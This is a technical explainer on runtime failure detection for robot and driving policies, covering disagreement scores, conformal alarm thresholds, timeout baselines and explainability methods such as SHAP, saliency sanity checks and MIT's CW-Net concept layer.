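D = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

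Suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise. If both batches are half left and half right, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the old plans all go left and the new ones all go right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Sentinel adds up D over the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, so mild but persistent jitter can also trigger an alarm.

The score can also rise when nothing is wrong. If the old plans are evenly split and the robot then commits to the left, D = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) criticise the measure for this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The measure also misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, because its plans agree with one another.

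### Novelty and uncertainty inside the policy

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues propose, uses two other signals. The first is how unfamiliar the policy's internal features z are. A network g with fixed random weights converts z into a list of numbers, and a second network f learns to reproduce that list on successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between the two outputs:

s = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖

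Because f has learned to copy g only on familiar features, the distance between their outputs tends to grow on unfamiliar ones. The second signal is entropy, which measures how widely a batch of plans is spread over the possible movements. It stays low if the plans form two tight groups, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high, so a strange-looking object should not stop a robot whose plans still have low entropy.

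Neither signal requires examples of failure, which is useful because nobody can list every way a policy can fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways one policy fails to put a square on a peg, including dropping it early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted. The paper's monitor, FAIL-Detect, also learns only from successful runs.

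*SAFE* trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to compute a failure score from the features in the policy's last layer. Features from failing runs tended to gather in the same region across different tasks, which suggests that one detector could work on tasks it was not trained on. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. Drawing ten plans instead of one, as a monitor that checks for disagreement between plans might, made two of the policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

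### A vision-language model as judge

The other part of Sentinel looks for cases where a robot is confidently doing the wrong thing. It gives a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, a video of the run so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt tells the model to write and answer questions about how the robot and objects are moving, compare the progress with the time left, and finish with "ok" or "failure".

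A model that monitors a robot for failures needs video, not just the latest image. Given only the latest image of a robot closing a box, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every successful run a failure. Given video, it wrongly flagged 9% of successful runs on that task, but 95% on another, in which the robot had to cover an object with a blanket. Agia and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the blanket task instead. Because error rates can differ this much between tasks, a developer would have to test the model separately on each one.

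The researchers queried the GPT-4o judge only twice per run, and it took 14 seconds on average to respond. An object falls one metre in less than half a second, so a verdict on a dropped object would come far too late. Erratic movements are also hard to see in a video with about one image per second. The researchers therefore rely on the judge only for failures that develop slowly.

Newer methods estimate progress faster. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress from the policy's features with a linear calculation trained only on successful runs. A progress estimate must also be able to fall when the robot makes a mistake. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) develops an estimator that can do this on two real logistics tasks, using recordings that include mistakes and recoveries.

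### Setting the alarm threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction, the method that puts error bounds on forecasts, can also set an alarm threshold from successful runs alone. Engineers record n successful runs, take the highest score from each, and sort these scores from smallest to largest. If a is the false-alarm rate they will accept, the threshold is the score with rank

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

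where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 50 and a = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − a) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so r is 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest score, which is the second highest.

If a new successful run resembles the calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among the 50 old ones. Two of those positions are above the 49th score, so using that score as the alarm threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at any time during the run to at most 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th score would raise this to 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the limit. The calculation uses one score per run because successive moments in a run are not independent.

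The guarantee is an average over the sets of calibration runs that the engineers might have recorded, so the true false-alarm rate for a particular set may be higher. For 50 runs and the 49th score, there is about a 28% chance that the rate exceeds 5%.

Small samples weaken the guarantee further. With ten runs, the formula gives ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11, but there is no eleventh score. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores guarantees only a rate of 1/11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues calibrated their real-robot test on ten runs and used the 95% level, which ten runs cannot guarantee.

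Some scores are normally higher at certain stages of a task, so several monitors use a threshold that changes during the run. *Foresight* (2026) sets it at

threshold(t) = μ(t) + qσ(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of the successful runs at time t, and σ(t) measures how much those scores vary. To choose q, engineers take each calibration run, with score s(t), find its largest value of (s(t) − μ(t))/σ(t), and rank these values. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats the false-alarm level of its similar threshold as approximate because it omits the correction for small samples.

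None of this guarantees that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the false-alarm limit.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors on ordinary runs of a two-armed robot, then gave the robot either a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula or a green cloth instead of the white and grey ones in its training data. Most monitors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms were somewhat reasonable. In simulation, however, the original thresholds still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 cm.

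Recalibrating under the new conditions helped, but engineers must collect successful runs for each change, and some changes are hard to notice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear and sensor drift can make the expected error rates wrong, and suggests recalibrating during long deployments. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating on deliberately altered scenes makes detection more robust.

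### Detection rates, false alarms and timing

The table gives Sentinel's results on two simulated tasks and one real task. The times for the simulated tasks were measured with objects that the researchers had resized or moved.

| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | Plan disagreement | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| | Judge | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
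| | Either | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
| Covering an object | Plan disagreement | 12% | 7% | 7.7 s |
| | Judge | 85% | 7% | 12.0 s |
| | Either | 88% | 11% | 8.7 s |
| Pushing a chair (real) | Plan disagreement | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| | Judge | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| | Either | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The disagreement score caught nearly all the erratic failures in the box-closing task, but hardly any of the failures where the robot moved smoothly and put the blanket in the wrong place. Its average detection time on the blanket task is early, but that average includes only the few failures it caught. The chair test had ten successes and ten failures, so a single run changes the rate for either group by ten percentage points.

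FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals indicate a failure, which should reduce false alarms. Römer and colleagues tested it with three kinds of threshold on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes wrongly flagged | First alarm, as share of maximum run length | Covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
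| Conformal, changing over time | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |
| Separate quantile at each time step | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |

The main results use the last threshold, which detects the most failures but flags about a third of the successful runs. The conformal thresholds also produced false-alarm rates above the 1–10% limits the researchers had set, probably because the tests included altered objects and starting positions. With the last threshold, raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal where a failure could injure someone, but with the constant threshold, which caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successful runs.

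FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% on four simulated tasks and 74% on two real ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues averaged the best of several scores in each setting, while a user would have to choose one in advance. On average, alarms came before a successful run would have ended. The main score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's disagreement score.

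*SAFE* reports an average AUROC of 78% on unseen simulated tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative. It also tests the detector on 13 real-world tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In two of the real-world failures shown in the paper, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

### A clock that predicts failure

Successful runs in these tests often stop as soon as the robot finishes, while failed runs continue to a time limit, so a long run is probably a failure. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing the monitor with a clock that reads no sensors. They calibrated the clock on successful runs in the same way as FIPER and compared the balanced accuracy of the two.

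| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER, only runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking blocks | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Folding a pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks, but it did so by waiting until most successful runs had finished, when an alarm gives little warning. On a measure that scores late alarms lower, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel. The last column compares runs that have lasted equally long, which removes the clock's advantage. FIPER still did better than chance there on sorting and stacking, the two block tasks with small robot arms, but not on the T-shaped block.

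The clock also did well on Sentinel's released data. On the real chair task it scored 90%, compared with 75–85% for versions of the disagreement score and 95% for GPT-4o, a difference too small to be reliable with 20 runs.

Li and colleagues then confirmed the cause on 816 new simulated runs. The clock scored 50% when every run lasted equally long and 96.5% when successful runs stopped early. In another test of 1,248 runs, adding a visual monitor to information about the robot's state and actions raised the AUROC by 0.35 percentage points, short of the two points they had set as a practical target. They conclude that useful early warning has yet to be established.

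A timeout takes almost no effort to add, so a learned monitor is worthwhile only if it warns earlier or catches failures that a timeout would miss. Testing this requires knowing when each failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels runs frame by frame to mark when the robot first clearly departed from its task, so alarms can be compared with that moment instead of with the end of the run.

### A factory workcell and the response to an alarm

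Few of these experiments let the alarm change what the robot did, but *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) did so on a real two-armed workcell at Siemens. One arm picks up a reel and hands it to the other, which places it in a tote. A vision-language model with about four billion parameters runs on a local graphics processor and uses the instruction and recent camera images to identify the current phase, a failure or the end of the task. Each check takes 180–200 milliseconds, so such checks need not be as slow as Sentinel's were in 2024.

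In 40 trials there were 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 by running a recovery routine that engineers had prepared. It completed 35 trials. If each failure occurred in a different trial and would have ended it, only 22 trials would have succeeded without recovery, but Ajith and colleagues report no trials without the monitor. They saw no unnecessary recoveries, though with only 40 trials the true rate of these could be as high as about 7%.

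The monitor needed labelled examples of failures. A harder recorded test of four tasks measured average precision for failures, which is how well a model ranks failures above normal moments. The monitor scored 46% after training on 52 labelled runs and 72% after training on 100. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general robotics model given only a few examples, scored 33%.

*SAFE* lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help as possible responses. The suitable response depends on the failure. A robot that has missed a grasp can try again, but backtracking will not repair a broken part, and a stopped arm may still be holding something heavy. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses separate thresholds for successes and known failures to also identify runs that fit neither. A robot could use a prepared recovery for a known failure and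 call a person for an unfamiliar one.

Even a 0.2-second check uses nearly half the time an object takes to fall one metre. These monitors can save a task or call for help, but an arm working near people still needs a separate safeguard, such as a protective separation distance, that works whether or not the monitor has detected a failure.

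## Computing explanations for an existing system

A failure score can stop a robot arm mid-task, but it doesn't show what went wrong, and neither does the output of the network that controls the arm. To find the reasons without rebuilding the system, engineers can probe the network by changing its inputs or tracing its arithmetic backwards. They can also use the rules, logs and specifications of the surrounding software, which people wrote and can read.

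### Heat maps from gradients

A gradient heat map marks the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive. If F is the network's score for "cyclist" and x is the list of pixel values, the map is

E = ∂F/∂x

A large value means a slight change in that pixel would change the score a lot. The calculation needs access to the network's weights but takes only one backward pass, the same process that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights.

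When a network is already certain, its score hardly responds to small changes, so the gradient can be close to zero even for pixels that matter. Integrated gradients deals with this by fading the image in from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients along the way:

Eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Each step of the fade requires another backward pass. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, takes gradients at the last convolutional layer, where each value corresponds to a region of the image. Its map is coarser but requires only one backward pass.

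### LIME and SHAP

LIME does not need the weights. For an image, it hides random combinations of patches, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the numbers w₁ to wₙ are the explanation. Because the copies are random, the explanation can change from one run to the next. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) reports substantial differences between five LIME runs on the same image. In an accident investigation, two experts who run LIME on the same decision could get different explanations.

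SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the n input features, and the payoff is the model's output. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

The sum runs over every set A of features that leaves out i, and v(A) is the output when the model has only the features in A. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in A come before i.

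Suppose a model computes a braking score from the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with the distance alone, 0.3 with the closing speed alone and 0.9 with both. Two features can come in two orders, so each order counts for half:

φ(distance) = ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

φ(closing speed) = ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35

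The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But 0.3 of that rise comes from the combination of a short distance and a high closing speed, and SHAP splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only 0.45 and 0.35 cannot tell that the short distance alone would have raised the score only to 0.4, perhaps too low for the car to brake.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other data, and the result depends on which data the engineer chooses. An exact calculation also needs the model's output for every combination of features, which is four for two features and more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation described in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025), fits a weighted linear regression instead.

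### Counterfactuals and surrogate models

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a planner brakes whenever the car is less than two seconds behind the car ahead. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 m behind, the gap is 1.5 seconds, so the planner brakes. It would not have braked if the distance had been 40 m, or if the speed had been 15 m/s. Both explanations are correct, so someone has to decide which is more useful.

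With a network, engineers do not know the rule, so they must search for such changes, running the network at every attempt. The search time varies, because a few numbers are easy to change but an altered camera image also has to look realistic. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, describes a generative model that redraws a driving scene with slightly changed objects so that engineers can see which ones affect the decision.

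A surrogate is a second, more readable model that imitates the first. Engineers train it on the first model's recorded inputs and outputs. A surrogate such as a decision tree needs only a few comparisons per decision, so it can easily run live. Accuracy is a bigger difficulty than speed because, as Rudin objected, a simpler copy must sometimes be wrong. In one project in the 2024 review, researchers trained a set of decision trees to predict a camera detector's score from information about the surroundings, then used Shapley values to measure each condition's influence. Such a surrogate might show that the detector does worse in rain, but it could not show which part of an image caused a particular miss.

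### Which methods can run on a moving machine

The table gives average times per explanation. The figures for photographs come from *Fusion-CAM* (2026), those for satellite images from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), and those for business data from *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024). The mammogram figures come from the breast cancer study. The studies used different computers, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

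| Data | Faster method | Slower method |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Grad-CAM, 0.02 s | Score-CAM, 3.4 s |
| Satellite images | Grad-CAM, 0.12 s | LIME, 28.6 s |
| Mammograms | Grad-CAM, 0.29 s | LIME, 50.5 s |
| Business data | LIME, 0.1 s | SHAP, 30 s |

Score-CAM also produces a heat map, but it runs the network many times instead of using gradients. Whether LIME or SHAP is faster depends on the model. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), LIME was far slower than SHAP on boosted decision trees, for which a fast version of SHAP exists.

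A car that processes ten images a second has 0.1 seconds for each. Grad-CAM could keep up on a suitable computer, but LIME could not keep up on camera images. Smaller inputs take less time, but SHAP can still be too slow. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a study of mobile phone networks, estimates that SHAP with only 16 samples would add 15 milliseconds to a prediction that takes 5. A method using five backward passes added 2.8 milliseconds and stayed within the 10-millisecond limit. Real-time systems must also allow for the slowest runs. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026), LIME took 0.28 seconds on average for sensor readings from a data centre, but the slowest 1% of runs took about 0.67 seconds or more.

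*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) describes a tool, INCX, that saves most of this time without access to the weights. INCX applies linear transformations to existing heat maps instead of running the detector many times for every frame. On four sets of driving videos, it was about a hundred times faster than the best existing method, with explanations of similar quality. However, a reused map may go out of date if the detector starts to rely on a different part of the object.

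A robot that has stopped and is waiting for an operator can afford a much slower method. So can an engineer with a recording.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A heat map that highlights a cyclist looks right whether or not those pixels caused the output. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes making correctness part of the definition of an explanation. Without that condition, a clear but false account could count as one. Attention weights, which some networks compute as they combine parts of the input, are a common source of such accounts. They take almost no extra computation to obtain, but Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that they may look plausible without being faithful to how the network produced its output.

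Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that are now a standard reference. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so its heat maps should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

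Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of its values became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird in the image remained visible, so someone looking at the map could have mistaken a partly randomised network for a trained one.

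*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the 2018 tests depend on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. A method that failed the 2018 tests may therefore still suit some uses. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the network has learned, not that it marks the right pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle uses than networks that assign one label to a whole image.

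In a deletion test, engineers remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than when they remove random pixels. But an image full of black patches is unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by retraining networks on images with the pixels already removed. Several explanation methods then did about as well as a random ranking. However, retraining tests a new network instead of the one that needs explaining.

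What replaces the deleted pixels can also determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six methods changed with the replacement. Another test is whether the values add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to satisfy this condition pass automatically. In the braking example, assigning 0.8 to the distance and 0 to the closing speed would also pass.

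The most convincing test of an explanation is to intervene on the supposed cause. If an explanation attributes braking to a cyclist, engineers can remove the cyclist from a simulated scene, leave the cyclist's shadow, and run the scene again. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a similar test to a language model, comparing SHAP values with the effects of changing 116 internal features. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered and close to zero for whether it raised or lowered the output. Driving networks may give different results, but engineers cannot tell how to correct a system without knowing whether a factor raises or lowers its output.

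### Explanations from rules and specifications

Rules written by people are easier to explain than a network. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, describe how a machine could use such rules in a cycle called MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. The software monitors the machine's behaviour and analyses whether someone needs an explanation, for example because a situation is rare. It builds the explanation by tracing the events that led to the current state, then explains those events in a form that suits the person.

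The cycle needs a model that links actions to their causes. Schwammberger and Klös propose extracting it from a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with conditions and clocks. Engineers may already have written one to verify the system. In their example, each car approaching a crossing broadcasts a priority number that increases the longer it waits. If another car's number is at least as high, the first car returns to an earlier state and does not enter. The condition on that transition is the reason for the action. An engineer could see both numbers, while a passenger would be told that another car has priority.

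This explanation is exact as long as the car's software follows the automaton. Schwammberger and Klös present a process and an example but no implementation, so the method remains untested on a moving car.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies a similar idea to a rover that inspects drums in a nuclear waste store. A rule-based program makes the main decisions, and all information passes through it. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the software can retrieve the stored belief that an obstacle was in the way and the rule against collisions. If an inspector asks why the rover cannot go to waypoint X, the software tries out the instruction without moving the rover and reports that X is too close to a drum. The inspector could therefore check safety rules before the rover enters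 the store.

Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system either. They restrict neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects, but those networks remain unexplained. If the vision network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover correctly reports that it changed route to avoid an obstacle it had detected, even though the store contains no such obstacle. The architecture allows an image of the supposed obstacle to accompany the answer, so the operator can spot the mistake.

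Turning stored facts into fluent sentences can take longer than retrieving the facts. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a robot's knowledge base supplied the facts and a language model worded the explanation. The whole process took 10 to 20 seconds in informal measurements, which is acceptable after an event but slow for a conversation.

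### TRACE

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) simulates a framework called TRACE, which records the reasons for every decision a warehouse robot makes. The first layer links each detected object to the sensor readings behind it, and the second records what the robot inferred from the objects. The third stores the chosen action, the alternatives and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen differently. The fourth compares the intended movement with the actual one and saves the record.

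In one simulated case, the robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 m away and the collision risk was 0.70. According to the record, it would have slowed instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator would learn much more from this than from a heat map, although the record does not show why the network classified a cluster of lidar points as a person.

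Temel reports that over 500 decision cycles, 98.6% of the factors behind decisions could be traced to sensor evidence, and 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. The second figure is doubtful, because Temel also counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which leaves 95.4%. Temel set the simulation to lose the reasons for a decision 2% of the time and the alternative conditions 2.5% of the time. If these faults are independent, they would make about 22 records incomplete. The experiment therefore largely measures the fault rates that Temel chose.

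The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because Temel estimated the scores for LIME and SHAP from their design without running them. No investigator tried to use the records. The overhead of 0.12 milliseconds per decision, about 0.1% of a 100-millisecond cycle, looks promising, but it comes from a simulation and not from a robot's own computer. Full records would take up roughly 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day.

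### Monitors whose alarms state a reason

Some monitors produce an explanation as part of their check. Kuznietsov and colleagues call this interpretable monitoring, in which a readable model checks the output of an opaque one. One monitor in their review checks a traffic-sign network by separately recognising colours, shapes and symbols. If the network labelled a sign "stop" but the monitor found a blue circle, the alarm could include that mismatch.

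Another monitor compares heat maps. It covers parts of the image in turn to see which ones affect the label, producing a map H, and compares this with a typical map Hₖ for sign type k:

D = ‖H − Hₖ‖

A large distance D means that unusual parts of the image determined the label. Such a monitor might detect when a network recognises a stop sign by a nearby pole, even if the label is correct. But covering each part of the image in turn requires many runs of the network, and the explanation is only as accurate as the heat map.

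Changes in explanations can also reveal that a machine's surroundings have changed. The 2025 work on monitoring without labelled data compares the distribution of SHAP values in operation with an earlier one. If a model starts to depend on different features, the monitor can raise an alarm and identify them without access to the correct outputs. Leaving out some features saves computing time, but the monitor may then miss changes that involve them.

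For planning, most monitors in the 2024 review use decision trees to judge actions such as changing lanes. The branch that leads to a rejection gives the reason for it. However, most of these trees use a description of the scene rather than camera images, so they share any perception errors in that description.

Kuznietsov and colleagues list greatly improved safety, or at least perceived safety, among the benefits of interpretable monitors. The evidence does not establish either, because the tests used recorded data or simulations and none included a user study. They also warn that the monitors add computing load and that a readable model may be too simple to recognise unsafe actions.

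### SAFEXPLAIN

The European project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from 2022 to 2025 under the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, worked on fitting learned components into the development process that safety standards require. Its progress report to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, covers the work up to March 2024. By then the partners had defined safety steps for collecting data, training a network and running it. According to the report, relevant bodies, which it does not name, had assessed these steps positively.

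The partners also developed three checks on a network's output. The first works as an OOD monitor and would flag a dog if the network had been trained only on people. The second works as an OMS monitor. The third finds images that contain too little information, for instance because objects overlap. An alarm that distinguishes these cases is more useful to an engineer than a single confidence score, since more training data may help the network recognize the dog but will not reveal a hidden object. BSC's *Safexplain* also describes running AI models several times in different ways so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure.

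In mid-2025 the project showed these parts working together in a small-scale demonstration of one spacecraft docking with another. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that the network influenced the manoeuvre but did not control it alone, while other software checked for drift and sensor faults. HiPEAC's announcement, *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), calls this demonstration and the matching car and rail cases "toy examples".

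A later live demonstration simulated a spacecraft approaching a satellite, with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances of the model. *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by AIKO, the company that led the space case, reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly the team injected, but does not give the number of anomalies or the rate of false alarms. The software ran on an NVIDIA Orin, a compact computer common in robots, so the demonstration showed that a network and its monitors can run together on the kind of hardware a real machine would carry. However, detecting a noisy image does not explain how the network estimated the satellite's position. AIKO calls explainable autonomy in space "a deployable reality", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulated approach with faults the team chose.

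## Planners built to give their reasons

Heat maps and surrogate models are used to explain networks that were not designed to be explainable, so someone has to check afterwards whether the explanation identifies the real cause of the network's output. Some researchers instead rebuild the planner so that it produces a reason with each path, such as a named concept, a sentence or a driving rule. That reason explains little if the planner would have chosen the same path without it.

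### The Concept-Wrapper Network

In September 2026, *Nature* published a study by MIT and the robotaxi company Motional of a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe the design in a preprint of the same study. Motional's experimental planner compares 146 candidate trajectories. In simplified form, it computes a list of features h for each candidate, and its last layer reduces the list to a score:

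s = w·h + b

The weights w determine how much each feature counts, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score. An engineer can see which features were large, but the features have no names.

CW-Net replaces this last layer with two new ones, a concept classifier and a new scoring layer:

c = σ(Ah + a)

s = v·c + d

The function σ turns each result into a value between 0 and 1. Each value in c belongs to one concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and a dashboard can show these values while the car drives. The new scoring layer uses only the concept values as input.

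The researchers froze the rest of the planner and trained only the new layers. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that they used 130 million labelled driving scenes. The new layers had to predict the labelled concepts and copy the original planner's decisions. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the classifier can recognise a cyclist only if the original planner's features already contain information about cyclists. Poor recognition of a concept can therefore reveal that the planner lacks information about it.

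Copying the old decisions changed driving performance by less than 1%, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the study's senior authors, also says that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so its mistakes are not evidence about Motional's current cars.

### Why the concepts count as causes

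Suppose the scoring layer uses only two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" with a weight of −3 and "keeping up speed" with a weight of +1. For the path that continues ahead, the concept values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the score is −2.7 + 1.0 = −1.7. For the path that brakes, the values are 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, which is higher, and the planner brakes.

An engineer can set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for both paths and leave everything else unchanged. The scores become 1.0 and 0.1, and the planner continues instead of braking. The concept therefore caused the planner to brake, in the sense that changing it changes the decision. An explanation from a surrogate model comes with no such guarantee, because the car never uses the surrogate to choose a path. This also answers part of Cynthia Rudin's objection to explaining an opaque model with a simpler copy,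 because the readable layer here is part of the planner itself.

The guarantee covers the planner's choice, but other software can still override that choice. One of the study's own tests contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking.

### Three tests on a track

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which is good evidence against the driver's explanation.

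In the cyclist test, the car repeatedly stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low, so the driver became more cautious. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter article on the *Nature* version, reports that later analysis found the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a rule-based backup stopped the car.

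The planner failed every time, leaving only one safeguard between the car and the cyclist, but someone who watched only the car's movement would have recorded a success. The concept display gave the driver a reason to doubt the planner before anyone studied the logs.

The low reading alone did not prove the fault, because a poor concept classifier could also have produced it even if the planner handled cyclists well. In the preprint, the bicycle concept has a precision of 0.00, which means the classifier correctly detected essentially no bicycles. Such a classifier would probably give a misleading reading beside any cyclist. Only the later analysis of the planner's inputs and the backup's interventions established the cause.

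The remaining test, with parked cars, used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the original planner and did not affect the decision. The classifier's output could still show what information the planner's features contained, but the argument about causes does not apply to it, because a concept can be easy to read from a network's features even if the network does not use it.

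### Wrong labels and hidden information

MIT News describes the explanations as accurate, but according to the preprint, the concept classifier had an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 77% (the share of real occurrences it found). At these average rates, if a concept were present in 100 scenes, the classifier would report it in 77 of them and in about 258 other scenes where it was absent. Such low precision is a serious weakness in a dashboard, because a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" light up wrongly three times out of four may learn to ignore it.

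A wrong label can still be a faithful explanation. In the cone test, the concept didn't match the track, but it was a useful description of the planner, which was acting on it. A driver can't tell from the display whether the planner mistook something for a stopped vehicle or the classifier gave the wrong name to something else in the planner's features.

Concept layers have another weakness, often called leakage. Because a concept value is a number rather than a yes or no, it can carry information to the scoring layer beyond the concept it is named after. For example, the difference between 0.61 and 0.64 for "close to cyclist" might indicate that the road bends. Training encourages leakage because the new layers have to copy a planner that used many unnamed features, and they can pass on information from those features only through small differences in the concept values.

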